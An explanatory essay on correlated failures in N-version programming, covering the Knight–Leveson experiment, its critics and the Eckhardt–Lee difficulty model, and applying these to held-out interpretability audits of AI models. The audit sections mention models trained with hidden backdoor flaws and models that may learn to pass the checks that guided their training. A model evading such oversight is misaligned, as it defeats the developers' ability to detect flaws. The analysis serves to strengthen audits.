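# Correlated failures in N-version programming and what they imply for held-out interpretability audits

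## What does N-version programming assume about failures?

N-version programming is a method of making software more reliable. Several teams write a program for the same task without consulting one another, a computer runs all the programs on the same inputs, and the system acts on the answer that most of them give. N stands for the number of programs, or versions. The method assumes that versions from separate teams will mostly fail on different inputs. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it keeps some inspection methods back for a final audit and expects them to catch what the earlier ones missed.

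Avižienis and Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes it as a software counterpart of redundant hardware. The underlying idea is much older. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) suggests that Charles Babbage was probably the first to recommend having two computers, who were people at the time, do the same calculation.

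### From spare parts to spare programs

Engineers have long built critical hardware in triplicate so that two working parts can outvote a faulty one. This works well against wear, because three pumps seldom wear out at the same time, but it doesn't protect against a design mistake shared by all three. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson mentioned an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

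Simcox (1988), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a memorandum for the British civil aviation regulator, points out that programs do not wear out as hardware does; a mistake is either present or absent. Three copies of one program that receive the same input in the same state will therefore fail together. Copies that run slightly out of step can avoid some of these shared failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records of Tandem computers, which ran two loosely coupled copies of the same software and survived 82% of software-caused failures, because many of those failures needed a particular internal state that only one machine was in. Protecting against the mistakes themselves, however, requires different code.

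A project manager writes one specification and gives it to N teams, with instructions not to discuss the work. The manager may let the teams choose their own methods, hoping their choices will differ naturally, or may require different programming languages or designs, which is known as forced diversity. Once the versions are finished, a supervising program gives them all the same data and waits for the results, with a time limit so that a version stuck in an endless loop doesn't hold up everything. A voter then compares the outputs and passes on the one that a majority of the versions agree on.

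Two correct programs that use different algorithms can produce slightly different decimal numbers, so the voter has to allow for small differences. Sometimes there is no majority, and the designer has to decide in advance what the system does then. Simcox's examples are ignoring the missing result, if fresh data arrive a moment later, or handing control back to a person.

### Faults, failures and independence

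A fault is a mistake in a program's text. A failure is a wrong output that a fault causes on a particular input. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues make the same distinction for computer systems in general. Between fault and failure they add a third term, error, for an incorrect internal state that may or may not affect the output. A fault can stay dormant for years if nobody enters an input that triggers it.

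A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time. Littlewood and colleagues explain that failure is still a matter of probability because nobody knows which input will arrive next. Each program has a fixed set of inputs on which it fails, and its failure probability is the chance that the next input is in that set. This probability therefore depends on how people use the program as well as on its code.

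A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs are identical. Not everyone accepted that identical outputs were unnecessary. Mark Joseph, a former student of Avižienis, held that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that, under the standard engineering definition, a system also fails if it produces no result when it should produce one. Otherwise, they argued, aborting on every run would make any program perfectly reliable. Their definition suits a system that has to keep working, but for a system that can safely stop, identical wrong outputs are much worse than differing ones.

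Two versions A and B have independent failures if knowing that A failed on an input does not change the probability that B failed on it. In symbols,

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails).

The versions' failures are positively dependent if the probability that they fail together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, and negatively dependent if it is lower. Littlewood and colleagues call negative dependence even better than independence, because one version is then especially likely to be right where the other is likely to be wrong.

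### The arithmetic

Suppose that each version fails on 1 input in 1,000, and that the failures are independent. A given pair then fails together on 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 of the inputs, or 1 in 1,000,000. With three versions and a majority vote, the system fails when at least two of them fail. There are three ways to pick the failing pair, plus the rare case in which all three fail, so with p for the failure probability of one version the total is

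3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which for p = 1/1,000 comes to about 3 in 1,000,000. Three mediocre programs have become one that is more than 300 times better than any of them. Five versions would do better still. A majority of five fails only when at least three versions fail, on about 1 input in 100 million.

One practical reason to get reliability by multiplying is that demonstrating it directly is very slow. According to Littlewood and colleagues, being 99% confident that a program fails no more than once in 1,000 uses requires about 4,600 uses without a failure, and once in 10,000 requires 46,000. At that rate, directly demonstrating 3 failures in a million would take some 1.5 million failure-free tests. Testing three versions separately to the 1-in-1,000 level would take about 14,000 tests, and multiplication would then give the 3-in-a-million figure.

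All of this depends on the versions failing independently, and even a modest departure from independence undoes most of the gain. Suppose that when one version fails, each of the others has a 1-in-10 chance of failing on the same input, instead of 1 in 1,000. Every pair now fails together on 1 input in 10,000. The three-version vote fails on between 1 and 3 inputs in 10,000, depending on how often all three fail together, so it is only about three to ten times better than a single program. Each version is still as reliable as before, so testing each one alone would show no difference.

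### Separate work, different faults, independent failures

People call the teams, the programs and the failures "independent", and these meanings are easily confused. Littlewood and colleagues at one point put the word in quotation marks for this reason, and note that only statistical independence has a formal definition. Each step in the usual informal argument needs its own evidence. As they describe it, the argument is that people work differently, so the programs differ, so the programs fail differently.

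Having teams work separately does not guarantee that their faults will differ. All the teams read the same specification, and if a sentence in it is ambiguous, several of them may misread it in the same way. The difficulty of the problem may be another cause of shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson suspected from the start that people working on the same hard problem tend to make mistakes at the same points, such as when handling boundary cases, even if they never meet.

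Programs can fail on the same input even when inspection shows that their faults are different. Suppose two programs count the days between two dates in this century or the next. One wrongly treats 2100 as a leap year. The other stores only the last two digits of each year, so it places 2100 before 2099. These mistakes are unrelated, but both programs will give a wrong count for any period that runs from 2099 into the spring of 2100. Knight and Leveson insisted on this point against critics who had counted identical faults and found few. A voter compares outputs, so the relevant question is whether failures coincide, and the only way to find out is to run the programs on many inputs and count the coincident failures.

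Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is justified only if their failures are statistically independent. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) distinguishes two assumptions behind N-version programming. The first is that separate development produces different faults, which makes coincident failures less likely. The second, which he calls much stronger, is that the probability of a simultaneous failure equals the product of the individual probabilities. Avižienis wrote of a "fundamental conjecture" that separate programming efforts would give a low probability of similar errors. Knight and Leveson objected that no experiment could test this conjecture because "low probability" has no number attached, whereas independence is precise enough to be disproved. Independence did not hold for the 27 programs in their experiment.

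Many engineers hold the weaker assumption without the stronger one. In the example above, with its 1-in-10 chance of failing together, the vote still beat a single program. But without assuming independence, engineers can't calculate how much the extra versions help and have to measure it.

### Early uses

N-version programming was already in use by the mid-1980s. Knight and Leveson's examples include the Airbus A310 system that controlled the slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. Two programs ran on different microprocessors, and the system continuously compared their outputs. If the outputs differed by more than a set threshold, the system disconnected itself after a fixed delay, and the crew could fly and land safely using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points, signals and traffic around Gothenburg. If their results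 differed, the signal lights turned red.

Both systems compared the outputs of two programs instead of taking a vote, since two programs that disagree cannot form a majority. Operators could tell from a disagreement that something was wrong, but not which program was at fault. That was enough in both cases because a safe action was available. If two versions each fail independently on 1 input in 1,000, the pair would stop on roughly 2 inputs in 1,000. It would continue with a wrong answer only when both versions failed and their outputs were close enough to pass the comparison, on at most 1 input in a million. The extra stops are acceptable on a railway but would not be on an aircraft with no backup for the function in question.

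Supporters also hoped to save money. Some proposed running two versions on huge numbers of test inputs and accepting any output on which they agreed, so that nobody would have to work out the right answers by hand. Knight and Leveson report another suggestion, which was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyist programmers and rely on voting to ensure quality. These savings depend on the same assumption as the reliability figures, because a test that only compares outputs will pass a wrong answer if both versions give it.

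The aircraft makers were more careful in their claims. The later Airbus A320, A330 and A340 also used diverse software, but Littlewood and colleagues note that their airworthiness certification did not rely on it. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted conversations between software and system engineers. Boeing regarded those conversations as an important defence against errors in the requirements.

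### The parallel in AI audits

N-version programming compares several programs, while an AI audit examines one finished model. A large language model's behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written code, so there is no readable program to check for faults. Researchers instead use interpretability methods to draw conclusions about a model from its internal computations. A probe, for example, is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Researchers might record activations while the model reads true and false statements, train the probe to tell the two sets apart, and then apply it to new text. A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then look at the texts that activate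 a feature to work out what it might represent. To test these methods, researchers build test models by deliberately training a known hidden flaw into a model, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and check which methods find it.

An audit examines the finished model with several interpretability methods before anyone relies on it. A held-out method is one that the developer uses only in this final audit, and not while training or correcting the model, on the argument that a model may come out of training able to pass the checks that guided it. An alarm from any one method is enough to prompt an investigation, so there is no vote. But the audit still makes N-version programming's assumption about mistakes, in this case that methods based on different principles will miss different flaws. Flaws correspond to inputs, and a method's misses correspond to a version's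 failures. If a probe misses 1 flaw in 10 and a search with a sparse autoencoder also misses 1 in 10, multiplying the two rates implies that both miss 1 flaw in 100. That figure is right only if a flaw that gets past the probe is no more likely than any other to get past the autoencoder.

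## What did the Knight–Leveson experiment find?

Several groups had built N-version programs before 1984, but nobody had properly tested whether the versions failed independently. Two of the earlier experiments assumed independence and counted an output as correct whenever both versions agreed. Others came across shared faults while studying something else. John Kelly and Avižienis found 21 related faults in one set of programs, and J. R. Taylor reported common faults in about half of the redundant software systems then in practical use in Europe. Knight and Leveson found this worrying but inconclusive, because none of these studies was designed to allow a valid statistical test. They set up a much larger experiment mainly to perform one.

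### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The programmers were students in graduate and final-year undergraduate classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote one Pascal program for the "launch interceptor" problem, which came from an aerospace company. The program is part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It receives a set of parameters and up to 100 points on a plane, which represent radar echoes, and has to determine whether to launch an interceptor.

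The program first works out whether each of 15 geometric conditions is true. One condition is true if any two consecutive points are further apart than a given length, and another is true if any three consecutive points are too spread out to fit in a circle of a given radius. The program then combines each pair of conditions with "and", with "or", or not at all, as specified in an input table. The result is a 15-by-15 grid of true and false values, which the program reduces to a list of 15. If all 15 are true, it signals a launch. The students' programs had to supply the intermediate values as well as the launch decision, so each input produced 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 true-or-false results.

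An earlier study at the Research Triangle Institute had used the same problem with three program versions and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it with those in mind. They also gave every student a function for comparing decimal numbers to six significant digits, because tiny rounding differences had looked like failures in the earlier study.

The students knew what the experiment was about and had instructions not to discuss the work with one another. They sent questions by e-mail, and if a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, everybody received the answer. They could consult any textbook or a mathematician. The researchers saw no reason to forbid shared textbooks, since two companies might also rely on the same one. On average the students reported spending about 5 hours reading the specification, 16 designing and writing the program,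 and 27 debugging it.

Each student had 15 example inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. The finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Every program faced a different set of 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all the programs and hidden the shared faults the experiment was looking for. The test could easily miss rare failures, since a program that fails on 1 random input in 1,000 will pass 200 of them about 82% of the time.

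Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all 27 versions on one million random inputs. The researchers compared the outputs with those of a twenty-eighth program, which they called the "gold" program. It had already run on several million test cases at the Research Triangle Institute, and a team at Virginia translated it into Pascal and checked it again line by line. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the gold program's.

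The reference program could itself have been wrong. If it shared a mistake with all 27 versions, the comparison would have missed some coincident failures, and the true number would be higher than the one reported. If it had made a mistake that none of the versions shared, every correct version would have appeared to fail on that input, but six versions agreed with it on all one million inputs.

Each of the million random test inputs represented an unusual radar event, whereas a real system's input would usually barely change from one second to the next. If an unusual event happens every ten minutes, the million inputs correspond to about twenty years of use.

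### Reliable programs that failed together

The programs were good, and mostly better than their authors expected. Asked to estimate how reliable their programs were, the students gave figures from 75% to 100%. In fact all 27 versions were right on more than 99% of the inputs, and 23 of them on more than 99.9%. The six that never failed came from both universities. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures in the million. (Ron and colleagues state that 24 versions failed at least once, but the original failure counts show 21.)

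On 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some coincident failures would have occurred even if the versions had been perfectly independent, in the same way that two unrelated people sometimes catch a cold in the same week. To find out how many to expect, Knight and Leveson took each version's observed failure rate as its failure probability. Call these probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p₂₇. If failures are independent, the probability that no version fails on a given input is

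P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

The probability that exactly one version fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

Each term in the brackets replaces one version's probability of success with its probability of failure. Whatever probability remains belongs to the inputs on which two or more versions fail:

P(more than one) = 1 − P₀ − P₁.

If failures were independent, the published failure counts would give a P₀ of 0.981165 and a P₁ of 0.018708, leaving a probability of 0.000127 that two or more versions fail on the same input. That is about 127 coincident failures in a million inputs. The experiment produced 1,255, roughly ten times as many.

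To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers calculated a z statistic, which expresses the distance between the observed and expected numbers in standard deviations. For n inputs, with K coincident failures observed and P short for P(more than one),

z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

If the failures were independent, the expected number would be about 127, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed 1,255 is about 100 standard deviations higher, and Knight and Leveson give z as 100.51. Independent failures would produce a z above 2.33 only one time in a hundred. Knight and Leveson therefore rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though their z was far higher than that level requires.

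Three or more versions failed together on 704 of the 1,255 inputs. By the same arithmetic, independent versions should have done so on less than one input in the million. Adding versions would therefore help much less than the arithmetic for a five-version vote suggests.

### One pair, and a cluster

Version 8, written in Virginia, failed on 323 inputs. Version 20, written in Irvine, failed on 936. If the failures were independent, the expected number of inputs on which both failed would be

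1,000,000 × 0.000323 × 0.000936 ≈ 0.3.

The actual number was 323. Version 20 failed on every input on which version 8 failed. Using version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have gained nothing, even though version 20 was right more than 99.9% of the time and the two programmers had never met. If a held-out method were related to the earlier methods in the same way, it would miss every flaw they had missed.

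Other pairs behaved very differently. Knight and Leveson published the joint failures for every pairing of a Virginia version with an Irvine version, and a few of them show the range:

| Pair | Failures of each alone | Inputs on which both failed | Prediction under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2.1 |
| 3 and 25 | 2,297 and 97 | 94 | 0.2 |
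| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 15 | 11 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0 | 0.6 |

The average amount of dependence in a group of programs gives little idea of how a particular pair will behave. Versions 6 and 22 were among the least reliable, yet they failed together about as often as independent programs would. Of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 never failed together. The dependence was concentrated in clusters. Version 25 failed 97 times, 94 of them with version 3 and 94 with version 8, so all three must have failed together on at least 91 inputs. Version 20 failed on those inputs too, since it failed wherever version 8 did. These four programs came from two universities 3,000 miles apart.

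The researchers found no sign that the shared failures came from students having attended the same lectures. In their first analysis, every common fault appeared in versions from both universities.

### Faults that several programmers shared

The researchers traced the failures to 45 faults in the programs. The number of faults in a version was a poor predictor of how often it failed. Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, whereas version 22 had three and failed almost eleven times as often.

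Many faults occurred in only one version, and these tended to be slips. One programmer forgot to assign a function's return value on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in that memory location. This caused 607 failures. Another passed the coordinates of three points to a function and typed the first point's y-coordinate in place of the second's. Surprisingly, the acceptance test didn't catch this simple mistake, but it caused only 1,297 failures in a million tests.

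The shared faults were subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference for angles between 0 and 180 degrees, since a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the programs compared numbers to only six significant digits, and near 180 degrees the cosine hardly changes. For example, an angle of 3.14109 radians differs from a straight angle, 3.14159, at six digits, but their cosines, −0.999999875 and −1, both round to −1.00000. A program that compares cosines will therefore treat three points as lying in a straight line when there is a slight bend. Depending on the version, this fault caused between 71 and 206 failures, but it made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times, so the same misunderstanding in four programs can produce very few coincident failures.

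The other example concerns three points on a straight line. A program can detect this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is zero if that point is at the end of the line and 180 degrees if it is between the other two. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. How often this fault caused a failure depended on the rest of the program. One version failed 231 times because of it and another only 37 times, but the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did.

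About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson offered two possible explanations. Programmers may make many similar mistakes. Or they may also make many different ones, but compilers and testing catch those more easily, so a disproportionate number of the remaining mistakes are shared. If the second explanation is right, better testing of each version would make the versions more reliable but leave a larger proportion of shared faults.

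### Was the specification to blame?

In Knight and Leveson's opinion, none of the common faults came from an ambiguity, inconsistency or gap in the specification. Such a flaw would have been the easiest cause to fix. They blamed the cosine fault on a poor understanding of computer arithmetic and the collinear fault on a poor understanding of geometry.

Some engineers still disagree. Tockey (2026) argues in *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a post to a system safety mailing list, that the results point to an incomplete or ambiguous specification, because the most common defects in the study included boundary conditions that the specification left out.

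The specification, an appendix to the 1986 paper, explicitly covers several boundary cases, such as which quadrant a point on an axis belongs to and what to do if two of the three points that form an angle coincide. It contains no warning about 180-degree angles or about cosines, but it still determines the right answer in both cases. It requires angles and defines them, and whether three points fit in a circle has one answer even when they lie in a line. On these two faults, the researchers have the stronger argument. Tockey has a point if "incomplete" means that the document could have included warnings about the difficult cases, but writing such warnings requires knowing in advance where people will go wrong. The two examples also don't settle the question for the other faults. Ron and colleagues gave the same document to AI coding agents in 2026 and traced many shared failures to parts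 of it that were hard or ambiguous.

### Different mistakes on the same inputs

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later published the full analysis of the faults in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Unsurprisingly, they found that in some cases several programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which they took as a sign that some parts of the problem were harder than others. But they also found statistically correlated failures in programs whose mistakes seemed to have nothing in common. Knight and Leveson wrote that the faults were sometimes in completely unrelated parts of the programs, which puzzled them for some time.

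Knight and Leveson attributed the shared failures to special-case inputs that cause difficulty at several points in the solution. For example, when three consecutive radar points lie in a line, two programs can fail for different reasons. One tests whether the points fit in a circle with a formula that divides by the area of the triangle they form, and it crashes because that area is zero. The other handles circles correctly but mishandles an angle of 180 degrees.

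The radar coordinates in the experiment were all multiples of 0.1 between −40 and 40, so exact alignments like this were much more common than they would be among unrounded random numbers. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports this detail and also maps the inputs that triggered particular faults, by varying two coordinates over a fine grid while holding everything else fixed. The failures formed solid patches, with no correct answers inside them at the resolution of the grid. A grid with steps of 0.2 was fine enough to show one patch, but another required steps of one millionth. Random testing will seldom hit a patch that small. Two patches can overlap even when different mistakes produced them, as long as both surround the same awkward arrangement of points.

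Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to software development methods would probably do little to reduce these failures. They also proposed a formal model of how different faults cause correlated failures. At about the same time, other researchers developed probability models that explain the result more generally, starting from a similar idea about difficult inputs.

### What the critics objected to

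Avižienis criticised the experiment repeatedly in the late 1980s, together with Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, three of his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Knight and Leveson replied in 1990, quoting the objections one by one and answering them with evident irritation.

The critics complained that the programmers were students who had written their programs alone as a class project. In UCLA's own study of flight-control software, the programmers had worked in pairs for twelve weeks in the summer, on a salary. Knight and Leveson answered that those programmers were students too, and that they saw no reason why a salary or the time of year should prevent people from making the same mistakes. One of their Irvine programmers had more than ten years of professional experience, and that programmer's faults caused failures that correlated with those of a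 Virginia student who had none. They also suspected that students would make more random mistakes than professionals, in which case professional teams might show more dependence. This is only a guess, though a reasonable one. Most of the 27 programmers had worked for less than a year outside their degree courses, and one experienced programmer is too few to generalize from. The objection therefore limits what the experiment can tell us about professional teams, but it gives no reason to think that their failures would be independent.

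Critics also complained that the program was small. Its specification was about six pages long and one student wrote the whole program in 327 lines, whereas the UCLA flight-control study had a 64-page specification and programs of at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson replied that both were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 to 100,000 lines. They also argued that UCLA's specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the short specification had limited diversity, but the launch interceptor program was still small. Knight and Leveson had already acknowledged in their 1986 paper that large systems have many faults in the connections between components, and that their results applied only to small pieces of such systems. They thought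 it realistic to study small pieces, since few projects could afford to write multiple versions of more than their most critical functions.

Avižienis went further and denied that the experiment had tested N-version programming. He called it a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his own published definition of N-version programming, which was writing N versions independently, and had kept the programmers apart by the same rules as UCLA. They had not required the students to use a single development method, but that did not mean the students had no method. The students' programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA study by Kelly, although his inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty.

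The critics also argued that UCLA's more careful process had produced different results. Their evidence was that only one pair of identical faults appeared among the 82 removed before acceptance. But this is a count of faults, and nobody had tested whether the failures in that study were independent. Testing after acceptance exposed five more faults, two of them identical, which fits the idea that shared faults are the ones testing misses. A NASA group that included Kelly later ran the statistical test on 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected independence, which leaves little support for the objection about method.

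Joseph considered 200 acceptance cases far too few for software on which lives depend. Knight and Leveson agreed, but replied that the students had already tested their own programs and that the 200 cases only ensured each version was fit to take part in the experiment. The million random inputs, which Joseph had taken for testing, simulated years of use, with a mix of inputs that people at Boeing considered realistic. Heavier testing might not have removed the shared faults. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had tried extensive testing on eight versions of another program, and found that it was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson's reply suggests that if programmers tend to overlook a certain case, the people who write the tests will probably overlook it too. But this is only one study and a plausible mechanism, and the 1986 data can't rule out that programs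 tested to aviation standards would show a different amount of dependence.

Kelly and others also objected to the experiment's all-or-nothing rule for counting failures, which they called extreme. A version failed if any one of its 241 results was wrong, so two versions could count as failing together when one was wrong about the third result and the other about the ninetieth. With three versions, a voter that took a separate majority on each result could still get both right. Knight and Leveson report that a recount with separate votes on each result gave the same outcome as the original. The recount also weakens Joseph's claim that only similar errors matter, because each result is either true or false, and two versions that are wrong about the same one must give the same wrong answer.

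### What the authors did not claim

Knight and Leveson formally concluded only that the assumption of independent failures did not hold for this problem. They wrote that the result might or might not extend to other programs, and asked for more experiments to find out.

Knight and Leveson didn't claim that N-version programming was useless, and in their data voting helped considerably. The 27 versions form 2,925 different groups of three. Averaged over all of these groups, a majority vote would have failed on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single version, a 19-fold improvement. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about 1 input in a million, an improvement of more than 600-fold. An engineer who assumed independence and multiplied the failure rates would therefore have overstated the benefit by a factor of more than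 thirty. Les Hatton later used the same data to argue that the smaller improvement can still be worth having. Littlewood and colleagues also consider the evidence clear that diversity brings some improvement over a single version, and say the disagreement is about how much.

Knight and Leveson therefore recommended waiting for more evidence before using N-version programming in crucial systems whose safety analysis assumed independent failures. A system could perhaps still reach its reliability target with more versions, if its designers used a model that allowed for coincident failures. In 1990 they added that the technique would not be their first choice, and that they did not trust it to deliver the extreme reliability that aviation demands, which in practice means no more than one failure of a critical system in a billion flight hours. They complained that almost nobody had compared it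 with spending the same money on better testing or on mathematical proofs of correctness.

Knight and Leveson also doubted that separate teams would produce enough variety by chance. Hardware engineers study how their components might fail together, then change the designs to remove the causes they find. Knight and Leveson thought software might need an equivalent method, and warned that it would not be simple.

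## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

Programs can fail together far more often than independence predicts, even if their programmers never influence one another, as long as some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) proved this in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their main paper.

### A population of possible programs

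Nobody knows which inputs a program will fail on before someone writes it. Eckhardt and Lee therefore treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that people might write to the same specification. Some of these programs are more likely than others, and a different programming language or group of programmers would change their probabilities.

The difficulty function, written θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn in this way fails on input x. Littlewood and colleagues illustrate it with an invented case in which there are only four possible programs and five possible inputs:

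| | Chance that a team writes it | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.1 | correct | fails | correct | fails | correct |
| Program 2 | 0.2 | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 3 | 0.4 | correct | correct | fails | fails | correct |
| Program 4 | 0.3 | correct | correct | correct | correct | fails |
| Difficulty θ | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
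| How often the input occurs | | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |

Programs 1, 2 and 3 fail on input 4. A team has a probability of 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 of writing one of them, so θ is 0.7 for that input. "Difficulty" here means only that programs tend to fail on an input. An input can be difficult in this sense even if no programmer finds it hard, for example when most of them forget it can occur.

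In this model, two versions are developed independently if the outcome of one team's work does not change the probability of any outcome for the other's. Real teams are rarely so isolated, so this assumption is very favourable to N-version programming.

### Why isolation is not enough

Because the two teams worked separately, their versions fail independently on any given input x. If each version fails on x with probability θ(x), both fail on it with probability θ(x)².

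A user doesn't know which input will come next, so the calculation has to average over all of them. Let E[ ] stand for this average, with each input counting in proportion to how often it occurs. The probability that a single version fails on the next input is E[θ], and the probability that both versions fail on it is E[θ²]. Independence would require E[θ²] to equal E[θ]², which means that squaring first and then averaging would have to give the same result as averaging first and then squaring. The gap between the two is the variance of θ, a standard measure of how much a quantity varies around its average:

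Var(θ) = E[(θ − E[θ])²] = E[θ²] − E[θ]².

Rearranging this gives Eckhardt and Lee's result for two versions:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The variance is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if θ has the same value for every input that occurs. As Eckhardt and Lee point out, anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two versions developed in the same way is therefore assuming that every input is equally hard.

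For example, suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.5, and that θ is 0.001 for the other 99%. A single version fails with probability

E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599,

or about 6 times in 1,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability 0.00599² ≈ 0.000036. But the model gives

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0025,

which is about 70 times higher. Almost all of this comes from the hard inputs, where both versions fail a quarter of the time.

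The same result follows from asking what one failure reveals about the input. Before either program has run, there is a 1% chance that the next input is hard. If the first version then fails, that chance rises to 0.005/0.00599, or about 83%, because most failures occur on hard inputs. The second version will therefore fail with probability 0.83 × 0.5, plus a negligible contribution from the ordinary inputs, which comes to about 0.42. Without the first failure it would have been 0.006. In general,

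P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

Neither program affects the other. Their failures are related because both depend on the input.

*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a very similar model for hardware, which Hughes published in 1987, apparently without contact with Eckhardt and Lee. Hughes considered identical components in varying conditions. If one of two emergency cooling pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably harsh for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail too.

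Eckhardt and Lee show that failures can be dependent even when all the inputs are easy, because dependence comes from variation in θ across inputs and not from its level. If θ is zero for most inputs and slightly above zero for a few, the programs rarely fail, but their failures are dependent. Failures would be independent if θ were 0.5 for every input, even though each program would fail about half the time.

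### What happens with more than two versions?

If a system works as long as either of two versions works, its probability of failure is the probability that both versions fail together. Many reactor protection systems are designed this way, with two programs that can each order a shutdown. The same reasoning applies to an audit in which an alarm from any one method is enough.

Hard inputs make majority voting less effective. In the example above, a vote among three versions fails on half of the hard inputs, because each version is as likely to be wrong as right. The system fails on about 0.5% of all inputs, only slightly less than the 0.6% for a single version. If the versions failed independently, it would fail on about 0.01%. Adding more versions doesn't help on the hard inputs, since a majority of fifty-one versions would still be wrong half the time.

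Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for several invented distributions of difficulty. In one of them, θ, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is zero for nearly 99% of inputs and never exceeds 0.1, so nine programs out of ten would be right even on the hardest input. The average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A five-version vote fails about 100 times less often than a single version, but the independence formula predicts an improvement of more than 100,000 times. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, instead of the five needed if failures were independent. These figures depend on the chosen distribution. Eckhardt and Lee tried to choose one that seemed reasonable, but they had no data to show that it was typical.

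If more than half of all possible programs would fail on an input, each additional version makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a case in which reliability peaked at seven versions. They also proved that in ordinary cases, where no input would make more than half of all possible programs fail, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

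### What makes some inputs harder than others?

The model does not explain why θ varies. One obvious reason is that some parts of the task are harder than others. In Littlewood's example, an aircraft's flight-control software must handle both landing in severe wind shear and level flight in perfect weather. Programmers on any team are more likely to make mistakes in the code for the landing.

Programmers may also find the same inputs hard because they had similar training. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, mention shared education and reference books among the influences that isolating programmers from each other does not remove. If the usual textbooks skip a special case, most programmers a company might hire will be unprepared for it, even if they work separately.

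An ambiguous specification has a similar effect. If half of all readers would misunderstand a certain sentence, θ is about 0.5 for every input to which the sentence applies. Some teams may still read it correctly. Bishop describes the PODS project, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs to shut down a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the finished programs, they found seven faults. All seven came from omissions or ambiguities in the requirements, but five of them appeared in only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently.

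Other variation comes from the logic of the program. Suppose a program has to output "true" if any of several conditions holds. If it wrongly calculates one condition as true, the output will still be right whenever another condition really is true. The mistake changes the output only when every condition should be false. Suppose that happens on 1 input in 100, and that two versions contain different mistakes, each of which makes a condition wrongly true on 1 input in 10. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the two mistakes occur independently, both versions fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the inputs, or 1 in 10,000. That is 100 times as often as the product of their failure rates.

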